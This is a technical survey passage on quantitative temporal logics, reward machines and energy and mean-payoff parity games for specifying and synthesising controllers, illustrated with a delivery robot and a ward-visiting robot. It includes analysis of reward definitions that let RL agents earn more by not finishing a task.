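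Their tool Evrostos runs on top of the LTL model checkers NuSMV and SPIN. One case study uses a published model of an aircraft's wheel brakes. The assumption is that the power, the pumps and the hydraulic supply always work normally, and the guarantee is that a wheel never brakes inadvertently. They add a fault that makes the left pedal's sensor periodically miss a press, and consider what happens if the assumption fails finitely often. rLTL can directly show that the design is not robust, but LTL can't, because the LTL specification holds on such traces whatever the brakes do. Across all their case studies, they report a relatively small computational overhead over LTL.

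A runtime monitor, which reads only a finite prefix, can also report more with five values. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2018) develops such monitors using the translation into four LTL formulas. After the first three positions of trace A (dry, dry, wet), an LTL monitor for G ¬w reports a violation, and no later position can change that verdict. An rLTL monitor can rule out 1111 because of the wet position and 0000 because of the dry ones. The other three values remain possible after every longer prefix, so the monitor can never distinguish A from C.

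Anevlavis and colleagues point out that the original synthesis method assumes a hostile environment and can produce needlessly poor controllers. They cite later work on adaptive strategies, which exploit the environment's bad moves without being more complex. *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* (2019) combines rLTL separately with two other extensions of LTL, one that can express more properties and one that can bound waiting times. Neither combination increases the complexity.

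### Until with a minimum frequency

In 2012, Benedikt Bollig, Normann Decker and Martin Leucker introduced frequency LTL, whose until operator tolerates exceptions. The formula φ U^{≥c} ψ holds if there is a position j such that

- ψ holds at j, and
- φ holds at no fewer than c · j of the j positions before it.

With c = 1, the frequency until is the ordinary until. The formula ¬w U^{≥0.9} d requires a delivery before which at least 90 per cent of positions are dry. On trace A, the proportion first reaches 0.9 at the third delivery, so the formula holds. Unlike the average-until, the frequency until compares the proportion with c but does not return it as a value.

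No algorithm can decide whether a formula of frequency LTL holds on at least one trace. The original proof of this contained an error, which *Erratum to "Frequency Linear-time Temporal Logic"* (Bollig, Decker and Leucker, 2020) corrects. The corrected proof uses a two-counter machine. Like the proof for the average-until, it tests whether two counts are equal by requiring each of two symbols to fill at least half of the positions before a marker.

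Bollig and colleagues represent two counters with four symbols. The symbols a and b stand for the counters before a step, and a′ and b′ stand for the same counters after it. Each of the pairs {a, b}, {a′, b′}, {a, b′} and {a′, b} must fill at least half of the positions before the marker. The first two pairs are disjoint, so each fills exactly half, and the same holds for the last two. So a occurs as often as a′, and b as often as b′. Commands that change a counter count as an extra symbol.

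Their formulas refer to the last occurrence of a symbol, so no later marker can hide an error. The argument again works backwards from the final step.

*"Most of" leads to undecidability* (2020) studies operators that refer to earlier positions, such as P_{<20%} a, which holds at a position if a holds at fewer than 20 per cent of the positions before it. Bollig and colleagues note that satisfiability is undecidable even if the only temporal operators are F and a past operator for "more than half".

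The problem becomes decidable if percentages appear only in formulas of the form F(ψ ∧ P ψ′), where ψ and ψ′ are ordinary LTL formulas and P is a percentage operator, and if we combine these formulas with each other and with LTL formulas using only "and" and "or". The robot's owner can then require at least one delivery before which more than 90 per cent of positions were dry, but cannot require this of every delivery. Each percentage applies to one chosen position, so an algorithm can treat it as a single counting constraint on the whole trace. A requirement on every delivery could create infinitely many such constraints.

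### Long-run frequencies in random environments

Another operator, G^{≥p} φ, requires the long-run frequency of positions satisfying φ to be at least p. This frequency is a limit average, so the operator has a liminf version and a limsup version. The frequency of dry positions is 1 on A and B and 0.9 on C, so C satisfies G^{≥0.9} ¬w but not G^{≥0.91} ¬w. Unlike limit-average assertions about a single variable, G^{≥p} can contain temporal formulas, including other frequency operators.

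*On Frequency LTL in Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt and Krčál, 2015) shows that computing the probability that a Markov chain satisfies a frequency LTL formula is as complex as for plain LTL. For MDPs, it shows how to compute the highest probability of satisfying the formula if every frequency bound p is 1 and no negation appears outside a frequency operator.

Forejt, Krčál and Křetínský (2015), in *Controller synthesis for MDPs and Frequency LTL\GU*, allow any bound p but forbid U inside G or G^{≥p}. Their example is a server that learns on startup whether it is a load balancer or a worker. With probability at least 0.95, the following should hold:

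- If it is a load balancer, then at 99 per cent of steps or more, any request is forwarded at the next step and eventually confirmed.
- If it is a worker, then at 85 per cent of steps or more, it processes any request within two steps.

As with the long-run average G̃, steps without a request count as successes, so a load balancer that rarely gets requests can ignore them all and still meet the 99 per cent requirement.

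To find a policy, the algorithm first translates the formula into a deterministic automaton. For G^{≥p}(r → (g ∨ X g)), the automaton places a token at every position to track whether the inner formula holds there. If the position has a request r but no confirmation g, the automaton keeps the token for one more step and checks whether g holds then. Each token that ends in "true" gives a reward of 1, so the mean payoff is the frequency of positions that satisfy the inner formula.

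A token for r → F g might have to wait forever. To avoid this, the algorithm relies on F g eventually becoming permanently true or permanently false, depending on whether g occurs infinitely often. It considers both cases, counts the tokens accordingly, and has another part of the automaton check which case applies. The same method works for G, but it does not cover U inside G because the truth value of an until can keep changing forever.

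The remaining steps resemble those for LTL:

1. Form the product of the MDP and the automaton. The automaton's acceptance condition is a list of alternatives, each of which forbids visiting some states infinitely often, requires others to recur, and sets thresholds for mean payoffs.
2. For each alternative, delete the forbidden states and find the maximal end components. These are the largest sets of states and actions within which a policy can stay forever and travel between any two states.
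3. Decide in polynomial time whether a policy that stays in a component can meet the other conditions. The highest probability of doing so is always 0 or 1.
4. Find a policy that maximises the probability of reaching a component where it is 1.

The whole procedure takes doubly exponential time. It maximises the probability that the frequency reaches p, not the frequency itself.

### Counts, rates and clusters

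Both ways of grading "always dry" treat some very different robots alike. In this table, each position lasts one second:

| Wet positions | Robust LTL | Long-run frequency of dry positions |
|---|---|---|
| none (B) | 1111 | 1 |
| position 2 only (A) | 0111 | 1 |
| the first million | 0111 | 1 |
| one per century, forever | 0011 | 0.9999999997 |
| every tenth (C) | 0011 | 0.9 |
| 100 in a row out of every 1,000 | 0011 | 0.9 |
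| stretches of 1, 2, 3, … separated by dry stretches of 1, 4, 9, … | 0011 | 1 |

Robust LTL separates A from B, which have the same frequency, but it cannot distinguish one wet position per century from one in ten. It also gives G d the value 0011 on all three of the original traces, despite their different delivery rates. The frequency reflects these differences but, like any limit average, ignores finitely many violations. It also doesn't depend on how violations cluster, so the robot in the last row gets a perfect score even though it spends longer and longer periods on wet floor.

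In *Omega-Regular Robustness*, Fisman and Sudit (2025) want to preserve the ranking of the five values and add finer distinctions. For "always a", they want two violations at the start to rank above a hundred, and one violation in every 2,000 positions forever to rank above one in every three. For traces that eventually repeat, they define a value with three parts. The first shows whether the trace satisfies the specification, the second grades the repeating part, and the third grades what comes before it. When two traces are compared, a later part matters only if the earlier ones tie.

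To grade the repeating part, the method determines from the specification alone whether each position helps, harms or makes no difference, then roughly averages these effects. It also applies to requirements other than "always", and it can rank traces that satisfy the specification, for example by how quickly requests get a response. The automaton it uses may be exponentially larger than the smallest parity automaton for the specification.

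Since the repeating part takes priority, a million violations at the start still rank as better than one per century forever. Robust LTL gives the same order, as does the long-run frequency, by a tiny margin. An owner who will scrap the robot after ten years would probably prefer the opposite order. Discounted "always" gives that order, assigning 0 to the million early violations and almost 1 to a robot that first stands on wet floor after a century.

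## Semirings, reward machines and graded rewards in training

In the older, semiring-based weighted automata, the specifier chooses how to combine the runs on a trace. Reward machines, which supply the rewards in much reinforcement learning with temporal tasks, are the special case with only one run per trace.

### One automaton, three semirings

A semiring is a set of values with two operations, called addition and multiplication, which need not be the ordinary arithmetic ones. Both are associative, addition is commutative, and multiplication distributes over addition. The set contains a zero, which leaves values unchanged under addition and makes any product zero, and a one, which leaves values unchanged under multiplication. In a weighted automaton over a semiring, the weight of a run is the product of its transition weights, and the value of a finite trace is the sum of the weights of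 all its runs that end in a final state.

Take an automaton with two states, "waiting" and "done". A run starts in "waiting". At a delivery it may either move to "done" or stay, and at any other position it stays. It never leaves "done", which is the only final state. The first ten positions of trace A have deliveries at 4 and 9, so two runs end in "done":

| | Boolean | Max-plus | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
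| Along a run | and | + | × |
| Across runs | or | max | + |
| Weight: wait, no delivery | true | 0 | 1 |
| Weight: wait through a delivery | true | 0 | 0.2 |
| Weight: move at a delivery | true | 0 | 0.8 |
| Weight: each step in "done" | true | 1 | 1 |
| Run that moves at 4 | true | 5 | 0.8 |
| Run that moves at 9 | true | 0 | 0.16 |
| Value of the trace | true | 5 | 0.96 |

The Boolean value shows that there was a delivery. The max-plus value is the number of steps since the first delivery. The last value is the probability that a sensor has detected at least one delivery, if it detects each with probability 0.8.

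Because of distributivity, we can keep one number per state instead of listing all the runs, of which there may be exponentially many. In the probability case, the numbers for "waiting" and "done" are (1, 0) at first, (0.2, 0.8) after position 4 and (0.04, 0.96) after position 9.

A reward machine has finitely many states and reads the labels of each step. *Numeric Reward Machines* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple form in which the current machine state and the labels determine the next machine state and a numerical reward. This is a deterministic weighted automaton, so each input has only one run and there is nothing to combine across runs. The undiscounted sum of the rewards is the automaton's max-plus value.

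### Discounted sums, averages and a matching logic

Discounted sums don't fit this scheme because the obvious way to combine two weights, x + λy, is not associative. With λ = 0.5 and three weights of 1, combining the first two first gives 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, while combining the last two first gives 1 + 0.75 = 1.75, the correct discounted sum. Manfred Droste and co-authors solve this by adding a discounting map to the semiring, here multiplication by λ, and applying it i times to the weight at step i. The map has to respect both semiring operations, and multiplication by λ does, since λ(x + y) = λx + λy and λ · max(x, y) = max(λx, λy).

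Averages have a similar problem. The mean of 1, 0 and 0 is 1/3, but averaging in pairs gives 1/4 or 1/2, depending on which pair is averaged first. Droste and Ingmar Meinecke's valuation monoids therefore replace multiplication with a valuation function, which maps a whole sequence of weights to one value. They keep an addition for combining runs. Limit-average automata are an example, with the supremum as the addition. As a result, one number per state is no longer enough in general.

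Monadic second-order logic, which quantifies over positions and sets of positions, defines exactly the languages that finite automata accept. In Droste and Paul Gastin's weighted version, "or" and "there exists" use the semiring's addition, while "and" and "for all" use its multiplication. In the max-plus semiring, "for all positions, 1 if there is a delivery and 0 otherwise" thus counts the deliveries. They had to restrict "for all" to make the logic match weighted automata exactly, because two nested "for all" quantifiers applied to the constant 1 give n² on a trace of length n, whereas the value of a max-plus automaton grows at most linearly. Over a valuation monoid, "for all" applies the valuation function, so it can take an average.

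### Why the product makes rewards Markovian

Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for each delivery until it first stands on wet floor, and nothing afterwards. The reward for its next delivery then depends on whether it has ever stood on wet floor, which its location alone doesn't determine. A reward machine can track this with two states, "dry so far" and "has been wet".

In the product of a reward machine and an MDP, each state is a pair (s, u) of environment state and machine state. The labels of each step and u determine the next machine state and the reward. Both therefore depend only on the current pair, the action and chance, so the product has the Markov property. Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* that learning algorithms then have the same guarantees as in an ordinary MDP.

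The learner can also reuse each step by computing the reward and next machine state that the step would have produced from every other machine state. This misleads the learner if finishing a subtask changes the environment. For example, once the robot has collected a box, the box's cell is empty, so later visits to the cell don't show what would happen in machine states where the box should still be there.

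The Markov property holds only if the pair contains everything the reward depends on. If the robot has to collect N boxes in any order, an ordinary machine needs a state for every subset of boxes, or 2ᴺ states. Levina and colleagues describe a numeric reward machine that replaces these states with a counter. But one machine state then covers many stages of the task, so the learner keeps overwriting what it has learnt. They warn that no policy can be learnt directly from such a machine, so they unfold the counter back into states before training. They then merge states that have the same remaining subtasks, depth and current objective, and the agent learns one policy per subtask and a separate rule for ordering the subtasks. This scales better than earlier methods in four test domains.

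### Quantitative reward monitors

Adalat and Belardinelli keep numbers in registers too, but theirs hold degrees of truth. Their specifications are temporal formulas on finite traces, with graded labels and Zadeh's connectives. Each formula has a weight ρ. Its monitor moves along a fixed chain of states, whatever the labels are, and the registers do the real work:

- **F ψ.** The register starts at 0 and keeps the highest value of ψ so far.
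- **G ψ.** The register starts at 1 and keeps the lowest value of ψ so far.
- **FG ψ and GF ψ.** The register holds the current value of ψ, since only the last position of a finite trace counts.
- **φ U ψ.** One register keeps the minimum of φ and another the maximum of ψ. A third keeps the highest value that the smaller of these two has reached.

At every step, the monitor gives a reward of ρ times the value of the formula's register. With several formulas, it adds up their rewards until a safety formula drops to 0, then gives a fixed reward ζ ≤ 0 for the rest of the episode. A formula counts as a safety formula if it contains no U after all negations have been moved inward to the labels. Because this rule applies only to complete violations, other rewards can still make up for a partial one, such as a slightly damp floor that may lower "always dry" to 0.9.

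The until construction fails on Adalat and Belardinelli's example, ¬a U (a ∧ F b), which requires b to occur at the first a or later. If a occurs at position 0 and b at position 1, the formula holds. But the minimum of ¬a drops to 0 at position 0, and the value of a ∧ F b stays at 0 because a is no longer true when b occurs. The registers therefore give 0 instead of 1. A correct monitor would record that a has occurred and then check for b. The experiments don't use until, so this error doesn't affect them.

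### Results in twelve environments

The experiments compare each environment's handcrafted reward with rewards from a Boolean monitor, which gives a reward only in accepting states, and from a graded monitor. They measure task completion with a score that depends on how the episode ends and is not given to the agent. The score is averaged over all of training, so both fast learning and good final behaviour raise it.

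| Task completion (%) | Handcrafted | Boolean | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99 | 5 | 95 |
| Cartpole | 45 | 31 | 33 |
| Mountain Car | 40 | 37 | 42 |
| Pendulum | 74 | 45 | 72 |
| Frozen Lake | 59 | 62 | 59 |
| Cliff Walking | 85 | 84 | 85 |
| Taxi | 71 | 47 | 53 |
| Bipedal Walker | 17 | 7 | 14 |
| Lunar Lander | 57 | 43 | 46 |
| Island Navigation | 97 | 76 | 77 |
| Conveyor Belt | 61 | 27 | 29 |
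| Sokoban | 50 | 52 | 53 |

The graded monitor beats the Boolean one in eleven environments, though by less than three points in six of them. The handcrafted reward is the best of the three in nine environments.

Grading explains only part of the two largest gains. In Acrobot, where a two-link pendulum must swing its tip to a given height, the graded monitor also rewards upward speed, and its weight for reaching the goal is 50 instead of 10. In Pendulum, the formulas and weights are the same, but the Boolean label "upright" requires the cosine of the angle to be exactly 1, which almost never happens in a continuous simulation. A Boolean label with some tolerance might have done much better.

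Adalat and Belardinelli give two reasons why grading helped little in the grid worlds. Labels based on distance can give high values to cells near holes and obstacles, which draws the agent into unproductive areas. The grids are also small enough for an agent to find a path without help. They therefore gave both monitors yes-or-no labels in Frozen Lake, Cliff Walking, Taxi and Island Navigation. Graded labels thus cannot explain the drop from 62 to 59 per cent in Frozen Lake, and neither can the formulas or weights, which are the same for both monitors. The cause may be the way the registers assign rewards.

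### A sum of register values

Because the monitor gives a reward at every step, the agent maximises the discounted sum of all the register's values, not the formula's final value. With the discount factor of 0.9 used in the grid-world experiments, a policy that raises F ψ to 0.6 immediately and never improves on it has a return of about 6 over a long episode, while one that needs ten steps to raise it to 1 has a return of only about 3.5.

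For the robot's traces with λ = 0.9, the totals are as follows, multiplied by 1 − λ so that the maximum is 1:

| Register | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| F d | 0.66 | 0.135 | 0.66 |
| G ¬w | 0.19 | 1 | 0.52 |
| G ¬w ∧ F d | 0 | 0.135 | 0.18 |

The first two rows are exactly the values of discounted LTL, although the monitor's logic has no discounting. In the third row, C scores higher than B even though C's register ends at 0 and B's ends at 1. C's register is 1 only at positions 4 to 6, but these early rewards add up to more than all of B's rewards from position 19 onward. If the specifier enters G ¬w and F d as separate formulas with weight 1 and ζ = 0, B scores 1.135, C 0.70 and A 0.19. The veto stops C's rewards at position 7, but C keeps those it has already received.

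An agent may even collect more reward by never finishing. Levina and colleagues (2024) analyse this for a machine that gives r for each step towards a target and R on arrival. If there are targets in two corners of a grid, every step can bring the agent closer to one of them, so walking back and forth forever yields r/(1 − λ), where λ is the discount factor. The agent takes a shortest path only if r < R(1 − λ), or r < 0.1 for R = 1 and λ = 0.9. Another of their machines gives a reward of minus the distance to the target at every step, so that delay lowers the total. Its transitions still depend on yes-or-no events such as arrival. In their tests, agents learned faster with either machine than with an ordinary one.

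The graded Acrobot monitor has the same weakness. Reaching the goal height ends the episode, so the agent gets the full 50 for height only once. Once the tip has reached 0.9 of that height, the agent receives 45 at every further step, minus 1 for time. By these definitions, the agent does better by stopping just short of the goal. Rewarding only the change in the register would avoid this, because without discounting the changes add up to the final value minus the initial one.

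### Registers outside the state

Adalat and Belardinelli define a product whose states include an environment state and a monitor state, but not the registers. Suppose the robot can reach the same tile by two routes of equal length, and the best value of ψ so far is 0.9 on one and 0.5 on the other. Both routes lead to the same product state, because the monitor's chain doesn't depend on the labels, but the next reward for F ψ may differ. The reward is therefore not Markovian on this product.

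They assert in their appendix that it is, adapting a proof from earlier work on automata whose states do keep track of the labels, but they give no argument for the registers. Adding the registers to the product state would restore the property. If the labels take finitely many values, so do the registers, but with continuous labels a tabular learner would have to round the register values. They also show that the number of monitor states grows only linearly with the formula, which is possible because the chain of states stores almost nothing.

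### Rewards from signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) grades measurements instead of labels. Its basic statements are inequalities such as "battery level ≥ 20", and its operators can have time limits. The robustness of a statement is the margin by which it holds, and is negative if the statement fails, so a level of 35 gives 15 and a level of 15 gives −5. STL combines margins by minimum and maximum, as LTL[F] does. Robustness depends on the history, so using it directly as a reward causes the same difficulty as the registers.

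*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) puts the necessary memory into the product state. For example, if the robot must return to base within 30 steps of every visit, each visit starts a new timer. The reward machine keeps a list of these timers and distributes a total probability of 1 across them and the automaton's locations. The reward at each step is r times the probability in accepting locations. The discount factor is 1 − r in accepting locations and 1 − r² elsewhere, so a reward of r at every step gives a return of 1.

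They prove that a policy with an expected return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. But few policies can reach this return if the task is to "eventually" do something, because the automaton has to stay in a non-accepting location until then. With r = 0.1, fifty such steps limit the return to 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, even if the agent always succeeds. A faster agent that often fails could get the same return.

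In five simulated control tasks, the agent had to visit two regions in order and avoid unsafe ones. Bozkurt and colleagues compared agents that used their machine with agents that were rewarded with robustness and used either a window of past observations or a recurrent network as memory. When they added a 30-step deadline for returning to the centre, the other agents did much worse, while agents with the machine still almost always satisfied the formula. Memory and reward both differ in this comparison, so it doesn't show which matters more. The experiments use a single discount factor of 0.99 instead of the two in the theory. A version of the machine with yes-or-no transitions satisfied the formula about as often as the graded version, but generally with smaller margins.

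In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026), Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé use STL formulas to trigger the transitions of an ordinary reward machine. In one of their tasks, a cart balancing a pole earns 1 per step at first, 2 after visiting a region on the left, and 10 while it is in a region on the right. Some agents stayed on the left and collected 2 per step. The researchers then added a second machine that ends the episode if the cart stays in the left half for 300 steps. With it, all ten training runs reached a total reward of about 3,000, whereas some had previously stayed near 800.

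### Differentiable rewards

In *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation*, Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025) start from plain LTL and make the automaton's transitions gradual. A label that stands for g(s) > 0 holds with a probability that rises smoothly with g(s). The automaton then has a probability of being in each state, and these probabilities are updated as in the probability semiring. The reward is proportional to the probability of being in an accepting state. Since every operation is smooth, a differentiable physics simulator can compute how a small change in an action would change the return.

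In their parking example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second has to stop between 10 and 20 metres ahead, before a strip of grass. Any constant deceleration between 2.5 and 5 metres per second squared works. The satisfaction probability is 0 for any other constant deceleration, so a driver who brakes too gently can't tell from it whether to brake harder. The smooth reward changes gradually near the two limits, though it is almost flat further away.

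Smooth labels can also give a high return to a policy that fails the specification. Suppose the robot never delivers, but the label d has probability 0.01 at every step. For GF d, the accepting state then has the same probability at every step, and the small rewards accumulate because the method discounts non-accepting steps very little. With discount factors of 0.99 for accepting states and 0.99999 for non-accepting states, the return is about 0.91, although the formula is false. This is more than the gap of 0.5 that the paper's bound appears to allow. Bozkurt and colleagues note that correctness requires probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 beyond some threshold, and they rely on numerical rounding to produce them.

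They tested the method on a cart-pole and three legged robots. Two algorithms that use the simulator's gradients learned near-optimal policies quickly. On the cart-pole, they needed 20 million steps, while SAC, a standard algorithm, received almost no reward in any of its five runs, even after 100 million steps. With yes-or-no rewards, the gradient-based algorithms mostly did worse than the two standard ones, SAC and PPO. But the standard algorithms did no better with smooth rewards than with yes-or-no ones. Adalat and Belardinelli's Pendulum agents, which also used PPO, did benefit from graded rewards, but the Boolean alternative there was a label that was almost never true.

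## Joining a Boolean requirement to a payoff: energy and mean-payoff parity games

Some graded rewards, such as the one for Acrobot, let an agent earn more by almost meeting a requirement than by meeting it. Another approach keeps the requirement Boolean and adds a separate payoff, usually in a two-player game on a graph. The requirement is a parity condition, which can express any LTL formula, and integer weights on the edges measure a resource or a reward.

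### Energy objectives

An energy objective treats the weights as changes to a counter, such as the charge of a battery, that must never fall below zero. A play with weights w₀, w₁, w₂, … meets the objective from an initial credit c if

c + w₀ + w₁ + … + wₙ₋₁ ≥ 0 for every n.

In *Energy Parity Games* (2010), Chatterjee and Doyen attribute energy games to Chakrabarti and co-authors (2003) and Bouyer and co-authors (2008). For a fixed initial credit, the objective is Boolean. The least initial credit with which the system can win is a grade, where lower is better.

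Suppose a robot moves between a charger, a hall and a ward:

- From the charger, it always goes to the hall. Charging and the trip together add 5.
- From the hall, the opponent sends it either to the charger, at a cost of 1, or to the ward, at a cost of 3.
- From the ward, the robot chooses between the hall, at a cost of 1, and the charger, at a cost of 2.

Value iteration, an algorithm by Brim and co-authors, finds the least credit f(v) for every vertex v. As *An Improved Pseudo-Polynomial Upper Bound for the Value Problem* (2015) explains, it starts with f(v) = 0 everywhere. It then repeatedly works out what each edge requires. An edge of weight w from v to v′ requires max(0, f(v′) − w), which is enough to pay for the edge and still have f(v′) left. The system takes the smallest such number at its own vertices, and the opponent takes the largest at the others. In the example, this gives:

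| Round | Charger | Hall | Ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

The numbers in round k are the credits that let the robot survive k steps. In round 1, the move from the ward that uses the least energy is to the hall. From round 2 onwards, moving to the charger is better, although it uses more energy. The numbers stay the same after round 3, so the robot needs a credit of 5 in the hall, 2 in the ward and none at the charger.

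If the charger adds only 4, the opponent can force a round trip through all three vertices that loses 1 each time, so the numbers keep rising. The algorithm can stop because, in a game with n vertices and weights of at most W in absolute value, a credit of (n − 1)W is enough from any vertex where some credit is enough. The limit here is 8, and the algorithm replaces any number above it with infinity.

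In the delivery robot example from the earlier sections, each delivery now has weight +4 and every other position has weight −1. On traces A and C, the counter falls by 4 before each delivery and then recovers, so both need an initial credit of 4. Trace B loses 15 in every twenty positions, so it exhausts any initial credit. A credit of 100, for example, lasts 130 steps. But B is the only trace that satisfies the owner's formula G ¬w ∧ GF d, so none of the three meets both the formula and the energy requirement. If the owner accepts the weaker formula FG ¬w ∧ GF d, trace A meets both.

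### Energy and the long-run average

The system can secure a mean payoff of at least 0 exactly when it can win the energy game with some initial credit. For another threshold ν, we first subtract ν from every weight. The equivalence holds because the winner of either game has a strategy that depends only on the current vertex, as *Fair Quantitative Games* (2025) notes. Once the system fixes such a strategy, the opponent can repeat any remaining cycle forever. A cycle with a negative total eventually exhausts any initial credit and makes the mean payoff negative. If there is no such cycle, the counter never falls by more than (n − 1)W, and the mean payoff is at least 0.

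A single trace can still satisfy the mean-payoff objective and fail the energy objective. If a trace loses 1 at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and has payoff 0 everywhere else, its mean payoff is 0, but its total loss eventually exceeds any finite initial credit.

### Upper limits and several resources

Real batteries also have a maximum charge. If surplus charge is lost, a capacity of 5 is enough in the first version of the three-vertex game. If exceeding the maximum counts as a failure, as it might for a water tank, the robot loses at every capacity, because the opponent can keep sending it from the hall straight back to the charger, and each round trip adds 4.

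An algorithm can handle a strict upper limit b by storing the counter's value in the state, which gives n(b + 1) states, a number exponential in the number of digits of b. Bouyer and co-authors proved in 2008 that the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

With several resources, the best move may depend on the past. Suppose a robot can either charge one battery by 1 and drain another by 1, or do the reverse. Repeating one move eventually empties a battery, but alternating lets the robot run forever. Velner and co-authors proved that deciding whether some credit is enough is coNP-complete when the number of resources is part of the input. Deciding whether a given credit is enough is 2EXPTIME-complete. For any fixed number of resources, Jurdziński, Lazić and Schmitz found a pseudo-polynomial algorithm.

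### A payoff that counts only if the requirement holds

Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jurdziński (2005), in *Mean-Payoff Parity Games*, combine the two parts differently. A play that satisfies the parity condition gets its mean payoff, and any other play gets −∞. No payoff, however high, can therefore compensate for a violation. With the weights +4 and −1, the robot's traces get these values:

| | A | B | C |
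|---|---|---|---|
| Least credit | 4 | none is enough | 4 |
| Mean payoff | 0 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Mean payoff if G ¬w ∧ GF d holds | −∞ | −0.75 | −∞ |
| Mean payoff if FG ¬w ∧ GF d holds | 0 | −0.75 | −∞ |

Whether A or B ranks first depends on the formula. Under the stricter formula, B ranks first despite its poor delivery rate because it is the only trace that qualifies.

In mean-payoff games and in parity games, both players have optimal strategies that need no memory. This is no longer true when the two objectives are combined, as Chatterjee and colleagues show with a game in which the system makes every choice. We can picture the system as a robot that moves between three vertices: a hub, a lobby and a ward. From the hub, the robot goes to the lobby or the ward, then returns to the hub. Each step at the hub or in the lobby earns 10, and each step in the ward earns 2. The parity condition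 requires infinitely many visits to the ward.

If the robot always chooses the lobby, it violates the condition and gets −∞. If it always chooses the ward, it gets (10 + 2)/2 = 6. If it makes k visits to the lobby before each visit to the ward, it gets

10 − 4/(k + 1),

which is 8 for k = 1, 9.6 for k = 9 and 9.96 for k = 99. A larger k is always better, so no fixed k is optimal. But the robot can increase k by 1 after each visit to the ward. It still visits the ward infinitely often, and its mean payoff is exactly 10.

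No strategy with finite memory can achieve this. With m memory states, there are 3m combinations of vertex and memory state, so the robot's behaviour eventually repeats a cycle of at most 3m steps. The cycle must include the ward, so the mean payoff is at most 10 − 8/(3m).

### Ever rarer service

The optimal robot makes 999 visits to the ward in the first million steps, and the 1,000th visit comes 2,000 steps after the 999th. A robot that doubles k each time instead of adding 1 also has a mean payoff of 10, but it makes only 18 visits in the first million steps.

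Both robots satisfy the formula, because GF puts no limit on the wait between visits. Each visit lowers the total payoff by 8 compared with staying away, but a robot can make its visits so rare that these losses don't affect the average. A person who asks for infinitely many visits probably wants regular ones, but a robot that maximises the payoff satisfies the formula while making the patients wait longer and longer.

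### Limiting the wait

One remedy is to accept slightly less than the best payoff. Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues (2009), in *Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives*, prove that for every ε > 0, some finite-memory strategy comes within ε of the optimum. They construct it by limiting how long the system may collect payoff before it must act to satisfy the parity condition.

The choice of ε then determines the quality of service. In the ward example, ε = 0.1 allows 39 visits to the lobby for each visit to the ward, so the ward gets one visit every 80 steps. With ε = 0.01, it gets one every 800. A designer who lowers ε to get a more accurate answer would therefore make the service worse.

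The designer can also put a limit on the waiting time into the formula. If the ward must have a visit at least every 20 steps, the best mean payoff is 10 − 8/20 = 9.6. This requirement is a safety property, and a counter up to 20 is enough memory for an optimal strategy. Bloem and colleagues object that a fixed limit is not robust, because the right number depends on the length of a step and the number of clients. Requiring only that some limit exists would rule out waits that grow without bound, but there would again be no best strategy, because a longer limit always allows a higher mean payoff.

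### Energy parity games

Chatterjee and Doyen instead combine the parity condition with an energy objective. Suppose the owner of the ward robot wants an average reward of at least 9. After subtracting 9 from every reward, a trip to the lobby and back gains 2, while a trip to the ward and back loses 6. Three trips to the lobby make up for one to the ward, so the robot can visit the ward every eight steps without running out of energy.

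If the owner demands an average of 10, a trip to the lobby gains nothing and a trip to the ward loses 8. Any initial credit runs out after finitely many ward visits, so the robot cannot win the energy parity game. It can still win the mean-payoff parity game with threshold 10 by visiting the ward less and less often. This strategy fails in the energy game because the losses are added up rather than averaged.

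With an average of 9, the energy parity condition would also accept a robot that saves up far more than it needs and visits the ward ever more rarely, though the robot doesn't need to do this to win. Chatterjee and Doyen prove that memory of size n · d · W is enough to win an energy parity game, where d is the number of priorities. If the requirement is to visit some vertex infinitely often, a winning strategy with finite memory also limits the time between visits. Otherwise the play could go round a loop that avoids the vertex, and the opponent could repeat that loop forever.

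Their winning strategy for this kind of requirement alternates between two memoryless strategies:

1. Follow a strategy under which every cycle either gains energy or, if it breaks even, visits the required vertex. Continue until the counter reaches 2(n − 1)W.
2. Go to the required vertex, which costs at most (n − 1)W. Then return to the first strategy.

If the counter never reaches 2(n − 1)W, the play eventually contains only cycles that neither gain nor lose energy, and these satisfy the requirement. The system needs memory to count energy, possibly a lot. In one of Chatterjee and Doyen's examples, a charger adds 1 unit of energy per step, and the path between the charger and the required vertex has n − 1 edges that each use W units. With ten edges that each use 1,000 units, the system must charge for 20,000 steps before each round trip.

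Energy parity games can also be used to solve mean-payoff parity games. To test whether the system can secure a mean payoff of at least 0, we raise every weight by 1/(n + 1) and solve the resulting energy parity game. Winning it guarantees a mean payoff of at least −1/(n + 1) under the original weights. Since the optimal value is a fraction with denominator at most n, it cannot lie strictly between −1/n and 0, so it must be at least 0. In the ward example with threshold 10, the increase is 1/4, and fifteen trips to the lobby then pay for one to the ward. (The theorem as printed omits the increase, but the proof uses it, and this example shows that it is necessary.)

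The increase is unnecessary if the system may use only finite memory. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026) proves that a finite-memory strategy can secure the parity condition and a mean payoff of at least 0 exactly when the system can win the energy parity game from some credit. Under such a strategy, there are only finitely many combinations of vertex and memory state. No reachable cycle of these combinations can have a negative total, because the opponent could repeat it forever and make the mean payoff negative. The counter can therefore fall only by a bounded amount.

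### Lexicographic payoffs and the arbiter

Bloem and colleagues study an arbiter, which grants clients access to a shared resource. Their initial LTL specification requires that every request eventually gets a grant and that no two clients have a grant at the same time. An arbiter that grants each client access in turn satisfies this specification, even when nobody has made a request. The designer could add a formula that forbids a second grant before a new request. They warn that such additions are easy to forget and hard to get right, and often make the specification impossible to implement.

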